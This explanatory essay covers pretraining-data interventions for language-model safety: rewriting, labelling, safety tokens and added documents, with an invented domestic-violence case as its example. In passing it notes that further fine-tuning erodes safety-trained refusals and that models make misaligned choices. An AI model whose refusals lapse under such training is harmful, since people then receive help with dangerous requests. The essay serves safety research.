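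The rewrite also needs to go in the right place. A preface that condemns Mark would do little if the training program splits the novel and the preface ends up in a different piece from the scene. A short passage right after the scene, in which Anna's sister asks about the wrist, would be more likely to be in the same piece.

Sam and colleagues tested when to introduce such text. They pretrained models on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text and adding the rewritten documents and refusals from the beginning, after 20 percent of the tokens or after 60 percent. With ordinary sampling, adding them after 20 or 60 percent often produced the safest models. Average scores on general benchmarks varied only between 35.6 and 37.2 percent, so the additions had little effect on general ability. Adding the text later also meant training on less of it, so timing and amount changed together. But more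 of it did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing itself matters.

### Labelling text

A developer can label each document by kind or quality without changing its text. The model can then learn that excuses for jealous men are common under one label and rare under another. When people use the model, the developer supplies the label whose patterns the model should follow.

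In an influential early test, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a toxicity classifier to mark every sentence in the corpus as good or bad, then trained a 124-million-parameter model on the marked text. When prompted with the good marker, the model produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. Because the abusive sentences stayed in the corpus, the model could still learn from whatever else they contained.

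*Aligning language models with human preferences*, a 2024 thesis, compares models on prompts designed to provoke bad output. It reports that labelling throughout pretraining always worked better than labelling only the last 330 million tokens, and tended to work better than labelling only the last 1.6 billion.

The most relevant experiment for genre uses the topic and format labels from Wettig and colleagues. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, put these labels in front of documents while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The labels did not make training faster, but they gave the researchers some control over what the model wrote. To strengthen a label's effect, they compared the model's raw scores for the next token with and without the label and exaggerated the difference:

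$$\ell=\ell_{\text{without}}+\gamma\,(\ell_{\text{with}}-\ell_{\text{without}})$$

The label has no effect at γ = 0, its ordinary effect at γ = 1, and an exaggerated effect above 1.

Fan and colleagues asked the model to complete "Julius Caesar was assassinated because", with one label for fashion and beauty and another for a personal blog. The reason it gave became more trivial as they increased γ, which sets how strongly the labels influence the text. At γ = 1, the model wrote that the assassins feared a threat to their power, then changed the subject to Roman clothing. At γ = 2, the reason was "his taste in makeup", and at γ = 4 it was too much jewellery.

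This is one example, chosen because it is funny, and the fashion label probably matters more than the blog label. But a researcher could use the same method to test the Mark and Anna case without training a new model. They could keep the topic at "Social Life", change the format from creative writing to news article to customer support, and measure how often the model excuses Mark in each. This would estimate how the model has learned to write in each genre, though it would not show which documents it learned from.

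A genre label can also replace one problem with another. In the invented example, a label for official records would reduce the romantic continuation from 7.3 to 1 percent, but it would introduce the word "altercation" and a mention of the fracture that omits who caused it. The developer would do better with labels for the framing, such as "excuses the violence" or "condemns the violence". Those labels need a classifier that can recognize an excuse in polite prose.

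Source addresses are easier to obtain. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web domain in front of its text. Prompting the trained model with Wikipedia's address made toxic output several times less likely than in ordinary use of a standard model. But a model trained only on text with addresses scored 28.8 percent on a science test when used without them, compared with 42.7 percent for a standard model. Gao and colleagues avoided this drop by leaving the addresses off for the last tenth of training.

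They also found that labels helped a 1.6-billion-parameter model match standard training with a third less data. Such savings may require fine-grained labels, because *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only these sped up pretraining. A developer who adds a few broad genre labels should therefore expect better control over the output but not lower computing costs.

#### Warnings inside the text

Maini and colleagues also labelled harmful passages by inserting a warning token at about 5 percent of the positions in each. When the finished model writes, a search program considers several continuations and repeatedly drops the half most likely to lead to the warning token. Together with the rewritten text, the labelling and search reduced compliance with harmful requests to about 8 percent after the mathematics training. A standard model that encountered the warning tokens only in post-training complied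 with about 30 percent. Sam and colleagues found that the search worked best when the warnings were present from the start of pretraining.

Li and colleagues went further and inserted a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every segment of at most about 100 words. In the world of invented drugs, this reduced harmful answers to 7.6 percent under one attack and 2.2 percent under the other, with 75 percent accuracy on harmless questions. It also made a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on real web pages more resistant to attacks.

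This method fits novels badly. A classifier would label the scene at the door before the story had shown whether Mark was wrong, so the scene would get the same label whether the novelist admires Mark or condemns him. The researchers also place an end-of-text marker after each unsafe segment so that the model learns to stop there. A model trained this way might end any story at the moment of violence, before any character could say that Mark was wrong.

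#### Would "this is fiction" help?

A model can correctly classify a story as fiction and still pick up habits from it. Models seem to know a lot about which things are fictional. When *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asked a model whether named things were real or fictional, the average probability the model gave to "real" was 0.994 for real things and 0.002 for well-known fictional ones. Yet Anthropic's stories about a well-behaved AI changed how models acted, even though they were plainly fictional. A label such as "this is fiction" would therefore be a weak safeguard if the model still treats Mark's motive in the novel as a normal account of why men hurt women.

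A label that explains what is wrong with a text may do more. O'Brien and colleagues included such explanations in the documents they wrote about a special mode of bad advice. After fine-tuning on risky advice written in German, in capital letters or in Shakespearean prose, their model gave risky advice less often outside that mode but still tended to pick up the style. Documents about deception and deliberate misuse also reduced risky advice, although they didn't focus on it. If this selective effect carried over to fiction, a developer might be able to keep the tenderness of romance and confine the excuses. The failures at other model sizes are a good reason not to count on it.

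The label's meaning also matters. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that an instruction describing an unwanted trait can stop a model from adopting that trait generally during fine-tuning, but only if the description fits the trait. An arbitrary code in front of dark romances would probably do little until other documents gave it a meaning. The right trigger may also still bring out the trait, so a user who asked for a dark romance could still get Mark's excuse, which is perhaps what a novelist would want.

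### Adding new documents

Adding text to the corpus has produced some of the largest effects in this field. For example, models made fewer misaligned choices after training on stories and reports about well-behaved AIs. For Mark and Anna, a developer could add support-service leaflets, advice columns, and news reports that state plainly who did what.

If every careful account of partner violence in the corpus is a leaflet, the model may learn to write carefully about it only in leaflets. When asked for a police summary, it may still write "sustained a fracture". The added text should therefore include police reports that name the person who caused the injury and romances in which Anna recognizes the grip as violence.

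In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) argues that removing bad examples of human conduct is not enough, and that models need stories of machines behaving well, much as children need stories with a moral. Unlike a child, though, a model would get these stories mixed in with a vast number of crime reports. Adding the stories would also leave existing excuses for harm in the corpus, and later training may favour either.

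### Lost skills and lost voices

One objection to changing the corpus is that dark fiction is useful. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classified 34 percent of the English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as involving fiction (195,271 of 573,453). Its definition was broad and included anything not grounded in real-world facts. A model that had never trained on convincing portrayals of abusers would serve many of these users badly, including a novelist who wants readers to understand why Anna stayed.

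Training on fiction may also help a model with other kinds of text. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, the model trained with novels was worse at predicting Wikipedia text overall but better at predicting words such as "you" and "could". Advice to Anna depends on such words because it addresses her directly and describes what might happen next. Literature also had some positive influence on the test of social reasoning, although the evidence was weaker than it first appeared. These findings favour rewriting or labelling novels over deleting them.

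Filters can also remove text by the people a developer most wants to hear from. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a web corpus whose makers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The list was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Only 31 percent of the removed documents were in groups of largely sexual text, while other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

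The corpus sizes that Dodge and colleagues report suggest another problem for fiction. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8 percent), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21 percent). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average of 430 for those that stayed. A longer document has more chances to contain a forbidden word, so a novel is much more likely to be removed than a leaflet.

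A blocklist that included "rape" would remove survivors' accounts and court reports while keeping a judgment that refers to "the incident". Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists for this reason. A classifier that considers context should do better, but it can also flag harmless pages. Maini and colleagues used two classifiers and kept the higher harm score, to miss as few harmful pages as possible. This produces more false alarms, which is tolerable if flagged pages are then carefully rewritten but much worse if they are deleted.

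The dialect figures come from an older corpus and from a program trained on tweets, so they don't measure what current filters do. They still give developers reason to compare removal rates by dialect and subject, and to read a sample of the text a filter would remove, before deleting anything.

### Who sets the tone

Rewriting at scale gives one model a lot of influence over moral tone. Maini and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to write over 100 billion tokens of safer text, and they instructed it to include disclaimers and explain why a subject is sensitive. Changing the format from lecture to podcast changes the style more than the judgement. A teenager asking about a possessive boyfriend might welcome that tone, but a lawyer drafting a neutral summary, or a survivor who has heard such warnings before, might find it patronizing.

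A developer can avoid some of this by requiring every account to be accurate about who did what, while still letting the amount of comment vary with the genre. The lawyer's summary can state that Mark broke Anna's wrist without calling him cruel. Compromise is harder where people disagree about the judgement itself, such as how much a man's own childhood abuse should count in an account of his violence.

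A few developers currently make most of these decisions, using models as classifiers. Leaving the corpus alone doesn't avoid the problem, because quality filters already change the balance between forums, news and fiction. If developers disclosed their decisions, others could at least object. Dodge and colleagues ask developers to document what they exclude as well as what they keep. Maini and colleagues propose a report card for each corpus, with the distribution of harm scores and the frequency of phrases associated with different harms. To cover framing, the card could also include how often accounts of partner violence name the person responsible.

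Outsiders can influence the corpus too. The volunteers who add animal-welfare facts to Wikipedia are an early example. Brazilek and Dunn advise writers to assert positions and avoid hedging, but groups that want to excuse violent husbands could use the same techniques, as could companies defending their products. Following this advice too closely may also make writing less honest. A reporter who doesn't yet know how Anna's wrist broke should say so, even if a model learns less from a hedged sentence. Adding sourced facts under an encyclopedia's ordinary rules is easier to defend, because other editors can check them.

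### Post-training as the cheaper remedy

Changing the pretraining data means training a new model, while post-training can start from an existing one. A few thousand summaries that state who caused an injury, paired with worse versions that don't, might be enough to stop an assistant from writing "Mark lost control". Adding an instruction to the prompt takes even less work, and in the 4chan experiment it reduced toxicity even in the model trained on clean text.

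Post-training works well for refusals at first. Right after safety training, all of Maini and colleagues' models complied with almost no harmful requests, whatever their pretraining data. They differed only after the extra mathematics training, which nearly quadrupled the standard model's compliance and had little effect on the models with safer pretraining. A company that controls its assistant can repeat its safety checks after every change, but once it publishes a model's parameters, anyone can train that model further without those checks.

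Korbak and colleagues also found that using labels during pretraining reduced toxicity much more than using the same labels to fine-tune a finished model. But a simple instruction during fine-tuning worked better than O'Brien and colleagues' midtraining documents. Changing the corpus is more expensive than post-training and doesn't always work better, so developers should judge any change to the corpus against post-training.

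Refusals are also a poor guide to framing, as the replies about the controlling boyfriend showed. If post-training taught the model to write gently about everything, more training of the same kind could make the problem worse.

### A procedure for deciding

A developer should first compare checkpoints to find when in training the excuse appears. If the model has learned to respond to genre labels, the developer can also check whether some labels make the excuse disappear. The results can help the developer decide where to make changes first.

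| What the tests find | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The model excuses Mark only when someone asks for a romance | Probably nothing |
| Neutral summaries excuse Mark only after post-training | Rewrite the suspect examples and repeat that stage |
| The base model excuses Mark under some genre labels and not others | Supply a better label, or label the framing |
| The base model excuses Mark under every label | Rewrite or add documents in several genres |

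The developer then runs a small test, training copies of the same checkpoint on either the changed text or an equal amount of ordinary text, with several random seeds, and giving all of them the normal post-training. One more copy should get only a post-training remedy. Repeating the test at a second model size is worthwhile because O'Brien and colleagues' method did not work reliably at other sizes.

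The test needs enough summaries to detect a realistic improvement. Suppose that the old model excuses Mark in 7 percent of summaries and the new one in 4 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, coders need about 900 summaries from each model:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.07\times0.93+0.04\times0.96)}{(0.07-0.04)^2}\approx 900$$

The developer then checks for damage by testing whether the model still writes a convincing abuser when a novelist asks for one, and whether it refuses harmless questions. *Safety Pretraining* is inconsistent about such refusals, since its introduction mentions a modest increase while its results section reports no downside. Coders should also score minimizing and dramatizing separately, in case the model makes fewer romantic excuses but invents more injuries, such as fractures. The developer should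 repeat all the measurements after further training on harmless data, because the differences between Maini and colleagues' models appeared at that stage.

If the change passes, the developer can apply it to the full training mix, in the amount and at the stage that the small test supported, and measure the finished assistant again. The developer should keep the removed documents and the originals of rewritten ones, and record why each was changed. If a survivor's account was removed because of a single word, the survivor could then appeal the decision and the developer could restore the text.
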